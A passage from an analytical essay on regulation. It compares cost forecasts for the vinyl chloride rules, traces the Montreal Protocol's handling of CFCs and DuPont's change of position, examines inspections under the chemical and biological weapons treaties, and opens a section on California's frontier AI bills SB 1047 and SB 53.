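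Harrington and colleagues also explain why forecasts of total cost tend to be high. An agency that expects a lawsuit bases its estimate on equipment it can prove exists, so it leaves out inventions like stripping. Companies complain when an estimate is too low but have no reason to when it is too high. The sample may also exaggerate the pattern, because eight of the 25 rules used charges or tradable permits, which are rare in practice, and agencies overestimated the cost of at least seven of those eight. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) draws a related lesson from the EPA's reappraisal of its mercury rule, that rules generally cost less when companies can choose how to comply.

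Vinyl chloride is therefore an extreme case. Harrington and colleagues cite a review that called the forecasts for it "the most blatant overestimates of compliance costs". The wider record gives some reason to discount forecasts of total cost, including claims about the cost of AI bills, but much less reason to assume that full compliance will be cheap.

### Benefits lost and products never made

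The Office of Technology Assessment did not try to measure how many cancers the vinyl chloride standard prevented. The four Goodrich workers had each spent at least fourteen years in the plant before becoming ill, so many cases in the 1980s would have come from exposure before the standard took effect. Benefit forecasts can be wrong too. The Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, written by critics of regulation, cites later reviews in which the research group Resources for the Future found that regulators had overestimated benefits by at least 25 per cent for ten of 22 rules or requirements and underestimated them for six.

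An overly pessimistic forecast can also lead to deaths by producing a weaker rule. In the ethylene oxide case, some participants wanted a limit of 0.1 ppm. OSHA chose 1 ppm because instruments could not reliably measure less, and better instruments appeared soon afterwards. Comparing forecast and actual spending on the 1 ppm limit cannot show how many people the stricter limit would have protected. Such comparisons also leave out rules that agencies abandoned because of pessimistic forecasts, some of which may have been correct.

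Compliance spending also leaves out products that companies never developed because their engineers were redesigning reactors, and factories that investors chose not to build. Two economic models published in 1990 suggested that such indirect effects raise the long-run cost of regulation to society by 30 to 50 per cent above direct spending. Harrington and colleagues caution that nobody has tested such models against real outcomes, and an average for all regulation may not fit a single rule. If the higher figure applied to vinyl chloride, the cost would rise to about $417 million, still less than half the original forecast.

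## Chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 1974–1990

In 1974, the year Goodrich reported the cancers among its PVC workers, two chemists in California suggested that another group of chlorine compounds, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), was damaging the atmosphere. CFCs were cheap and non-toxic, and manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean electronics. The United States could limit vinyl chloride in its own factories, but no government could deal with CFCs alone, because they spread through the whole atmosphere wherever people release them.

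The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland knew that almost all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. They reasoned that the gases would rise into the stratosphere, break down and give off chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer.

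### Contesting the science and the cost

DuPont, which sold CFCs as Freon, owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont at first joined other manufacturers in spending $3–5 million on academic research and asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs added more than $8 billion a year to the economy and employed over 200,000 Americans.

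The request for time was defensible, since nobody had yet detected any loss of ozone, but some of the company's language was less careful. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper, quotes a July 1975 trade magazine in which DuPont's chairman called the theory "a load of rubbish".

Some companies that bought CFCs began giving them up before the federal government restricted them. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other large companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols. According to the 1981 magazine article *Ozone Depletion Revisited*, Congress directed the EPA in 1977 to regulate unreasonable dangers to the ozone layer. The federal government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978.

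### From "not alone" to "all together"

American officials urged the European Community, the world's largest producer and exporter of CFCs, to do the same. The Community waited until 1980 and then cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by only 30 per cent from the 1976 level. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay, quotes Richard Benedick, later the chief American negotiator, complaining that the Community had shown "scant interest in CFCs".

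Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 per cent of the world market because of the aerosol ban. The ban also left them with idle plants, and the price of CFCs did not rise in real terms for more than a decade. The companies took this as proof that a country acting alone only loses business. But it was weaker evidence than it seemed, because CFCs cost a lot to ship relative to their price, so manufacturers sold mostly within their own regions. Much of the lost share was probably sales for the banned American sprays, not customers won by European firms. The companies' argument was stronger on environmental grounds, because American cuts would do little to protect the ozone layer if output grew everywhere else.

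In 1980 the EPA proposed extending its limits on CFCs beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the plan. The pressure to regulate soon eased, because the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss in 1982 and 1983 to 2–4 per cent, from 16 per cent a few years before, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new environmental rules. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes, all of which had proved either too toxic or too expensive to sell while CFCs remained legal.

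In 1985, British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted it, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs were the cause. The EPA's new head, Lee Thomas, nonetheless came to support ending CFC production after a petition from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. Multinational Monitor (1990) records that the interior secretary and the White House science adviser opposed him.

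In September 1986 the industry alliance, which had about 500 member companies, announced that it supported international limits. Hobson quotes its chair, Richard Barnett, as saying that large future increases in CFCs "would be unacceptable to future generations". DuPont waited for this announcement before revealing that it had changed its position too. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes to a book, lists an article that Barnett published in *The New York Times* in November, "The U.S. Can't Do the Job All Alone".

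The industry could have used Barnett's title in its 1980 campaign. If a national rule merely moves business abroad, that is a reason to oppose the rule, but an equally good reason to want an international one. The companies opposed national rules while they thought they could avoid regulation. Once they expected some rule to pass, they wanted an international one, like the firm bound by a state law in the two-firm game.

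European manufacturers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes. They reluctantly accepted a cap on world production, but only one high enough to let output keep growing. Benedick (2005) told a Senate committee that the European Community was "the primary opponent of action" and relied largely on "self-serving data" from a few companies, including Britain's ICI, France's Atochem and Germany's Hoechst. Benedick had negotiated against these governments and was hardly neutral, but Maxwell and Briscoe also describe them as rejecting the American approach. European firms still had an aerosol market to lose, which also meant that their governments could meet the first cuts fairly cheaply by restricting sprays, as the United States had already done.

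### The Montreal Protocol

Benedick recalled that few observers in 1986 and 1987 thought governments could agree. In September 1987 the United States and 23 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze each member's consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. The treaty weighted each chemical by its power to destroy ozone, so a country could begin with whichever CFCs were easiest to replace.

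The treaty also required members to review the cuts against the latest science at least every four years, starting in 1990. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals already covered could tighten the limits on them, and the new limits applied even to members that had voted against them. A government could therefore sign in 1987 without settling what had caused the ozone hole, and a sceptical one could hope the reviews would support its doubts.

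Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 units, imported 10 and exported 30 had consumed 80. This formula let a member meet its target by shipping CFCs to countries outside the treaty. The original remedy, printed in the East German law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), was that from 1993 members could no longer deduct exports to non-members. If 20 of the 30 exported units went to non-members, the country's consumption would then be 100.

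That clause was one of several trade measures, which are treaty rules that restrict trade with non-members. From 1 January 1990, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*. The treaty also restricted trade in goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could avoid the import bans if the members decided it was obeying the treaty's limits anyway. The chemical weapons treaty later used trade restrictions too.

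### Why joining came to pay

Suppose ten equal countries sell one another refrigerators, and each earns 1 unit a year from trade with each of the other nine. A treaty bans its members from trading refrigerators with non-members, and joining costs a country 4 units a year in more expensive chemicals. The example ignores the ozone layer itself, because one country's choice hardly affects it.

| Other countries that have joined | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out |
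|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 7 |
| 9 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 9 |

Without the trade ban, joining would cost 4 and staying out would cost nothing, whatever the others did, so every country would stay out. With the ban, a country does better to stay out until seven others have joined, and then to join. Under the ban, it is therefore stable for either every country or no country to join.

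The first countries to join a treaty take the greatest risk. The Montreal Protocol reduced this risk by taking effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. In the example, a treaty that takes effect once eight countries sign would also reduce the risk, because each would have seven fellow members, enough to make membership worthwhile from the start.

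The threat of losing trade is not enough to make some countries join. A poorer country that sells fewer refrigerators abroad might earn only 0.4 from each partner. Even when all nine others have joined, it would lose 3.6 by staying out and 4 by joining, so it would stay out. A grant of 1 a year would reduce the cost of joining to 3, and the country would join.

The 1987 treaty gave poorer countries more time but did not guarantee them money. As the Gesetzblatt der DDR shows, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay its cuts by ten years. Many developing countries were still reluctant to join, pointing out that rich countries consumed more than 80 per cent of the world's CFCs. But developing countries' own use was growing fast enough to cancel out the treaty's cuts.

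In London in June 1990, rich countries agreed to set up a fund to pay poorer members' costs. They promised to ease access to the new technology but refused to force companies to license it, which protected DuPont and the other large producers. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund still operates. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members agreed in November 2026 on a budget of $695 million for the following three years.

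Every country has since joined the Montreal Protocol, so there are no non-members left for comparison to judge how much the trade measures mattered. China and India had large markets of their own and less to fear from losing refrigerator exports. They waited for the fund before joining, which suggests that payment mattered more to them than the threat of trade restrictions.

### Why DuPont changed sides

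Maxwell and Briscoe call DuPont's decision to support international regulation the critical moment in the controversy. DuPont officials told them that patents had no influence on the decision, and Smith (1998) reports in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* that the company's CFC patents expired in the 1940s. Both accounts contradict the popular explanation that DuPont supported regulation because its patents were about to expire.

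Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise profit over other explanations. The two main CFCs had become commodities with thin margins, and large customers demanded discounts. Industry expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the engineering skill to make them. Nobody would pay such prices while CFCs were legal, so there would be no market for the substitutes until governments restricted CFCs. Small producers, especially in developing countries, would lose out. This is Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs, applied worldwide. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting alliance between industry and environmentalists "the green and the greedy", which is the same kind of partnership as Yandle's "Baptists and bootleggers".

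DuPont had few alternatives to sell in 1986, which is a problem for this explanation. It had dropped its research years earlier. When governments signed the treaty in 1987, a company spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times, in *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, that DuPont had spent $15 million looking for alternatives and needed another five to seven years. The new plants would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. She also said the treaty's cuts were unnecessary, which would be odd if DuPont were impatient to open a new market.

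DuPont's later conduct fits the profit motive better. By 1991 its substitutes were on the way, and its executives encouraged the EPA to bring the deadline forward. In 1990 they had fought limits on HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40 per cent of future CFC demand with HCFCs.

The threat of American regulation explains the timing in 1986 more convincingly. Joe Steed, who managed environmental matters for the Freon division, and Kevin Fay, the alliance's director, both believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry acted. EPA officials said that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from building up. The 1977 law required the agency to act, and environmental groups could sue if it did not. *Politics of the ozone layer*, an article published after the treaty, argued that even the agreed cuts fell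 short of what the law required. DuPont preferred a treaty weakened by compromise to a faster American phase-out that would not bind its foreign rivals. Private claims for damages probably mattered less, since Maxwell and Briscoe do not mention any.

DuPont said it had followed the science. In June 1986 Steed and Mac McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at the company, found that growing demand for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales. Their models predicted significant ozone loss if this growth continued. DuPont therefore said publicly that September that current emissions posed no immediate danger, but that emissions three to five times higher would cause serious depletion. A cap on output follows from that conclusion, and DuPont was willing to accept one.

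DuPont had faced frightening forecasts before. When the National Academy of Sciences predicted a 16 per cent loss of ozone, the company helped organise a lobby. In 1986, by contrast, the ozone hole had alarmed the public and a regulator was ready to act, even though scientists had not yet shown what caused the hole.

Scientific evidence better explains DuPont's next move. Shortly after the treaty was signed, aircraft measurements linked chlorine to the Antarctic ozone hole. In March 1988 an international panel that included McFarland reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3 per cent. The treaty still required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, yet within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making them altogether. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. But the company knew the report would lead to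 earlier deadlines, and its vice-president for external affairs wanted to announce a phase-out before a competitor did. An ICI executive saw no major shift, because it had been clear for some time that CFCs would be phased out.

*Protecting the Ozone Layer* (Parson, 2003) traces both the science and the politics from the 1970s onwards. The political scientist Robert Keohane praised Parson's original work on the role of scientific assessments, and an assessment clearly hastened DuPont's exit from CFCs in 1988. The prospect of American regulation best explains why DuPont gave up resisting in 1986. The company wanted the rule to cover everyone because it did not want to be bound alone and had a head start on substitutes.

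### What the treaty achieved

The London meeting of 1990 also replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and the United States later moved its own deadline to the end of 1995. Demand for CFCs fell faster than DuPont had expected. Rather than wait for DuPont's substitutes, electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or using processes that needed no cleaning. This eliminated the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress also imposed a windfall tax on CFCs, which took some of the profit created by their scarcity, and ordered an eventual ban on the most widely used HCFC.

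Members have now phased out 99.5 per cent of the chemicals that damage ozone, according to the Ozone Secretariat. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of progress. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributed its size to the weather. The hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much ozone-destroying chemical as in 2000.

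The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, and this exemption is slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that governments assumed only 0.5 per cent of these chemicals would escape. About 3.6 per cent actually escapes, and this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's report on the same research, *Repair delayed* (2026). The leaks could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

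### Greenhouse gases

Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed to phase them down too, again with money for poorer countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production peaked in 2023. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the phase-down will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. The method can therefore work on a greenhouse gas, at least one that chemical companies make for sale and can replace with another product.

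Carbon dioxide is much harder to regulate than CFCs. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated CFC production, and they could expect to earn more from the substitutes. Their customers had little reason to fight. If the CFCs in a $500 refrigerator cost $2, a substitute at ten times the price adds less than 4 per cent to the bill. Carbon dioxide comes from the fuel that most of the economy burns. A coal company cannot usually expect to dominate the market for whatever replaces coal, and a ban on trade in everything made with fossil fuels would stop most trade. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that the costs of climate policy would fall on concentrated groups while its benefits were widely spread, which on Olson's theory favours the policy's opponents. In November 2026, countries at the UN climate talks in Antalya failed to agree on a proposed pact (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026).

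## Inspections under the chemical and biological weapons treaties

The Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that companies made and sold openly, but a treaty against chemical or biological weapons has to deal with production that a government would hide, perhaps inside a factory that also makes ink or vaccines. Checking compliance can therefore mean sending foreign inspectors into private plants whose owners have trade secrets to protect.

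The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in 1993, has inspections that the American chemical industry helped to design and lobbied the Senate to accept. Negotiators spent six and a half years on a system for checking compliance with the biological treaty, but the United States rejected it in July 2001, partly to protect American companies' secrets.

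### How chemical inspections work

The chemical treaty lists nerve agents, mustard gas and other poisons, along with their main ingredients. According to the US *Senate Executive Report 104-33*, member countries must declare their weapons and weapons plants, and must require their commercial chemical companies to declare what they produce. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can check these declarations on site. The lists affect even ballpoint pen manufacturers, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, because some ink solvents are also ingredients of mustard gas.

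Much of a routine inspection is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant declares that it turned 100 tonnes of such a solvent into ink. Inspectors compare the plant's deliveries, the stock in its tanks and its sales. If the tanks are empty and the ink sold contains only 80 tonnes of solvent, the owner has to account for the other 20. The inspectors need to know how much solvent is in the ink, but not the rest of the recipe.

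A government could leave a chemical plant out of its declaration, but this is risky. Donald Mahley, the American negotiator on both chemical and biological weapons, said in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) that only a limited number of plants make the key ingredients for chemical weapons, and that these ingredients are so toxic and corrosive that the plants need recognisable equipment. An undeclared plant of this kind is suspicious whatever its owner is making, just as a private uranium mine would have been under the American plan of 1946.

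Members can also demand a short-notice challenge inspection of any site they suspect. The Los Angeles Times' *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism* presented this right as a major benefit of joining. No government used it in the treaty's first twenty-five years, so its practical value is hard to judge.

A challenge inspection could bring foreign inspectors into a plant that has nothing to do with weapons. The treaty therefore provides for managed access, which means showing inspectors enough to answer their question while hiding everything else. Staff can lock away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of touring them all, and can limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. If the inspectors are worried about a covered reactor, the company has to try to reassure them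 in some other way, perhaps with a sample from the outlet pipe, which can be tested for nerve agents without identifying its other contents.

### Why chemical companies wanted the treaty

The Chemical Manufacturers Association represented 193 companies with more than 90 per cent of American capacity for making basic chemicals. It had supported a chemical weapons treaty for more than a decade, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. The association helped write the rules on inspections and confidential information, then tested them in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants. The Federation's *Industry, business support CWC*, which describes these trials and argues for ratification, calls the resulting protections strong. Governments also held trials, and the records of the Conference on Disarmament,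 which negotiated the treaty, list a Spanish report on a trial challenge inspection in June 1992.

The trial inspections let companies see what an inspector could learn from their plants before any government was bound by the rules. The industry also helped write those rules, which gave it some of the control that firms usually fear losing to outside inspectors. An American company could refuse entry until the US government obtained a warrant.

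Companies could also lose sales under the treaty if their governments did not join. Members may not trade the most dangerous listed chemicals with non-members, and from 2000 this ban covered a second list with more commercial uses. Fred Webber, the association's president, warned in a letter quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC* that the industry could "lose hundreds of millions in overseas sales". The industry exported $60 billion a year, so the loss would have been less than 2 per cent of exports, though it would have been serious for the firms that sold the listed chemicals. The trade ban helps explain why the industry lobbied so hard for ratification, but it explains less well why the industry had backed a treaty since the 1980s, long before it knew whether the United States would join.

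Opponents said the inspections would burden companies that had nothing to do with weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* warned of heavy costs for chemical companies, and of inspections at farm businesses that used certain fertilisers or pesticides. The treaty's supporters expected it to affect about 2,000 American companies in some way. A senator had claimed in debate that the National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business lobby, opposed the treaty. A vice-president of the federation called this "100% incorrect" and said the group now believed its members would not be affected. The chemical industry's main associations supported the treaty, which made it hard for opponents to argue that they were defending business.

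The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 with conditions. One required the president to certify that limits on the most dangerous chemicals were not significantly harming legitimate chemical, biotechnology and drug companies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department. Another barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Congress later let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The sample ban and the power to refuse inspections made the United States harder to inspect than it was meant to be under the treaty.

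### The biological protocol

The Soviet Union joined the biological treaty in the 1970s and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly inside a civilian drug organisation. In 1995 the treaty's members began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement to help them check on one another. The Senate report noted that the Clinton administration was working to extend the biological treaty by drawing on the chemical treaty's inspections.

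By 2001 the draft was 343 pages long and full of disputed wording. The chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, replaced it with a 218-page compromise. Under it, governments would declare some of their biological sites, and international staff would make "transparency visits" to some of those. Members could also ask for an investigation if they suspected a violation.

The main American drug and biotechnology associations had endorsed the chemical weapons treaty, which included inspections, although it was aimed mainly at other companies' plants. But in the biological weapons talks, the drug makers' association opposed routine visits. Its members' most valuable secrets included how they grew and purified their products, which inspectors would want to examine.

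Mahley argued that inspections could expose commercial secrets. A competitor could use a plant's total capacity to estimate how large a market the company expects and how much profit it might make, and the arrangement of ordinary equipment to learn why one factory produces more cheaply than another. A company would therefore have to hide a great deal during a visit, and still could not be sure that the visitors hadn't worked out the rest. Hiding so much might also look like guilt. If a competitor or hostile government then accused the company of making weapons, the company could clear its name only by revealing what it had hidden. Mahley was speaking for a government that had decided to reject the text, so his account is weak evidence of how much companies would have lost.

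The government's own biodefence programme raised a similar problem. Biodefence laboratories study dangerous germs to develop vaccines, detectors and protective equipment, and an enemy could learn from a full account of their work which attacks the country could not yet stop. Mahley said that the United States had the most extensive programme in the talks and so had the most to lose. Leaving sensitive work out of declarations would let other governments use the same gaps to hide weapons research, but he said that declaring everything would make the risk to American secrets "truly unbearable".

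On 25 July 2001 Mahley told the negotiators that the United States could not support the text and that no changes would make it acceptable. He also complained that some countries wanted to use the protocol to end the export controls that restricted their access to biological technology. One delegation had asked to delete references to commercial secrets. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that reported on the session, many delegates were shocked that he had rejected the whole idea of a legally binding protocol. Whitehair and Brugger describe how the negotiations then broke down in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

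### Whether it would have caught anyone

Mahley's best argument was that the visits would hardly ever reach a weapons site. Almost any sizeable biological laboratory or factory can be put to military use, and he estimated that the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites. The protocol would have covered a small selection of them, and inspectors would have visited only some of those, which he called "twice-removed randomness".

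The table illustrates the difference with invented figures. It assumes that inspectors choose declared sites at random each year and that a weapons maker is equally likely to be at any of them.

| | Chemical plants | Biological sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that could make weapons | 200 | 10,000 |
| Sites declared | 200 | 500 |
| Visits a year | 100 | 50 |
| Chance of visiting the weapons site in one year | 50% | 0.5% |
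| Chance of visiting it within ten years | 99.9% | 3.3% |

More visits would not help much, partly because a careful government would use an undeclared site. Even if inspectors went to all 500 declared biological sites every year, they would have only a 5 per cent chance of reaching the site that was breaking the treaty. They might also fail to recognise it, since a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon. Because germs multiply, a government can also destroy its stock and start again from a small sample. If inspectors at the violating site noticed something wrong on one visit in five, the chance of catching the violator within ten years would fall below 1 per cent.

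Visits would also have been concentrated in countries with large biotechnology industries, which Mahley considered the least likely to be building weapons. Visiting every relevant site would have required more people with rare skills than any government was willing to pay for.

*The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) records that speakers for over 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks backed Tóth's text of the protocol as the basis for a decision. The Acronym Institute reported that Belgium, speaking for the European Union and eleven associated countries, rejected the American view that the protocol's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. But some diplomats suspected that other countries had endorsed the text only because they expected Washington to block it, which let them look cooperative without taking on its obligations.

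One could support the protocol without believing it would catch every violator. James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, told Congress that the text was clearly imperfect but would still make the country safer, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley, 2001). The Arms Control Association called rejection "a stunning mistake", because the defence secretary had just testified that thirteen countries were seeking biological weapons. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) described the American assessments as illogical.

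The table leaves out two possible benefits. If governments had to declare the sites best suited to making weapons, a violator would have to work somewhere less suitable, without the cover of a large commercial plant. Investigators could also have followed up intelligence about a particular site or an unusual outbreak of disease. Under the 1972 treaty, a government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where a veto can block any action.

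Mahley's two main objections are also in tension, because he said that visits would reveal too little to expose a weapons programme but enough to expose a company's secrets. Both can be true, since a visitor might learn a fermenter's capacity without learning what its owner plans to grow in it. But the protocol's safeguards would have reduced the commercial risk, and Mahley did not estimate how much would remain.

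The case against routine visits is convincing because they would probably have caught very few violators. It does not justify rejecting every binding arrangement, since investigations of specific suspicions did not depend on visiting randomly chosen laboratories. Mahley promised to seek agreement on a new approach within months, but a quarter of a century later the treaty still has no verification system.

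### Why the two attempts ended differently

Chemical companies had more to gain from the chemical weapons treaty than drug companies had from biological weapons inspections. Chemical companies risked losing exports if the United States stayed out of the treaty, and they had helped shape its rules. Drug companies faced no comparable loss of trade, so they had little reason to risk their secrets. Their opposition made it easier for the government to reject the inspections, but in his statement Mahley gave as much weight to biodefence and the weakness of the inspections as to the companies' concerns.

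Government secrecy may have mattered more than Mahley could admit. In September 2001 journalists revealed that the United States had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada and copied a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said both projects were defensive. A full declaration would have forced the government to disclose such work and defend it to other countries. The factory also supported Mahley's argument about detection, because its builders had used ordinary commercial equipment.

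Secrecy alone does not explain the difference, because the United States also had military and commercial secrets in chemistry. It still accepted challenge inspections there, even if Congress let the president refuse them. A clearer difference between the two technologies is how much inspectors can find out. At a chemical plant, they can learn most of what they need by testing for listed substances and checking the accounts, so the owner can keep the rest secret. At a biological plant, they have to judge what the owner intends, as the American consultants had said of nuclear plants in 1946. They therefore need to see more of the plant and still come away less certain. This made inspections a greater burden on companies and biodefence laboratories and reduced the security that anyone could expect in return.

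The change of president in 2001 probably affected the timing. Mahley said that American officials had raised the same concerns since 1995, but the Clinton administration had kept negotiating. A less hostile government might have bargained for an agreement limited to investigations, though it would still have faced countries that wanted an end to export controls in return.

### Inspections and talks in 2026

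Inspections have not prevented all use of chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared its stocks, but in May 2026 OPCW experts confirmed the discovery of dozens of weapons left over from Bashar al-Assad's government. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) reproduces a letter from weapons experts that describes this find and cites almost 14,000 reported incidents of chemical use in Ukraine since 2022 by Russia, which is also a treaty member. Routine inspections can show whether a declared plant is diverting chemicals, but they cannot stop a government that hides weapons or is willing to use them openly.

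The inspectorate is also short of money. The United States, its largest contributor, has not paid $17 million that it owes for 2026, about a fifth of the budget. In November, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual funds and planned to pause operations in December. The OPCW's financial advisers had already warned that it might have to cancel or postpone inspections. Erath attributes the missing payment to general scepticism in Washington about international organisations, not to opposition to this treaty.

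Members of the biological treaty put verification back on their agenda in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) covers the group's meetings in August 2026. On the first day, several delegations reopened paragraphs they had already accepted in private. By the end, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, but any government can still block it because the group works by consensus.

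The draft proposes another working group, open to all members, to discuss what verification might cover, but it would not create inspections. In August, delegates settled most of the list of topics but not whether any resulting arrangements could be legally binding. The United States raised questions about this. India wanted any system to treat all members equally. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the wider package in recent sessions. Members also continue a long-running dispute over export controls. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that some governments want easier access to biological technology, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that could help someone make a weapon.

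The working group has scheduled its last session for 7–11 December 2026 and will report to a conference of the treaty's members in 2027. The chairman wants that conference to put the group's decisions into effect at once, because the next one is not due until 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding" and that governments would not repeat the work.

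## State and federal laws on frontier AI in the United States, 2024–2026

Since 2024, US states have considered making American AI companies publish safety plans, report accidents and let outside auditors check their work. These demands are milder than the foreign factory inspections that drug companies opposed. The AI companies first fought over the contents of these laws. Many then asked the federal government for preemption, which would stop states from passing such laws at all.

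The laws apply to frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Legislators in California, New York and Washington have all used the same basic test, which is whether a developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train the model.

### California's first bill

The first major attempt was SB 1047, which the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers, before training a model, to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to infrastructure. From 2026,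 an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

The state's attorney general could have sued for damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer would also have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

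OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that rules of this kind should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made many of them, it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also building frontier models, supported the bill.

The critics' best argument was that SB 1047 might lead cautious companies to stop releasing open models, which would hurt the researchers and small firms that used them for free. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it. The bill partly allowed for this. Its shutdown rule applied only to copies that the developer still controlled, and a company that spent more than $10 million retraining someone else's model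 could become responsible for the result. But the original developer still had to take reasonable care against dangerous alterations by strangers, and nobody had established what reasonable care meant for such a new technology.

Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill already partly addressed this objection by letting a state agency revise the computing threshold every year from 2027. But the agency could not have removed the $100 million cost test, so a cheap but dangerous model would have stayed outside the law. Newsom's objection was a better reason to widen the bill than to leave expensive models unregulated.

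### What SB 53 left out

Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their June 2025 report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The bill does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, and the state does not set how strict the framework has to be.

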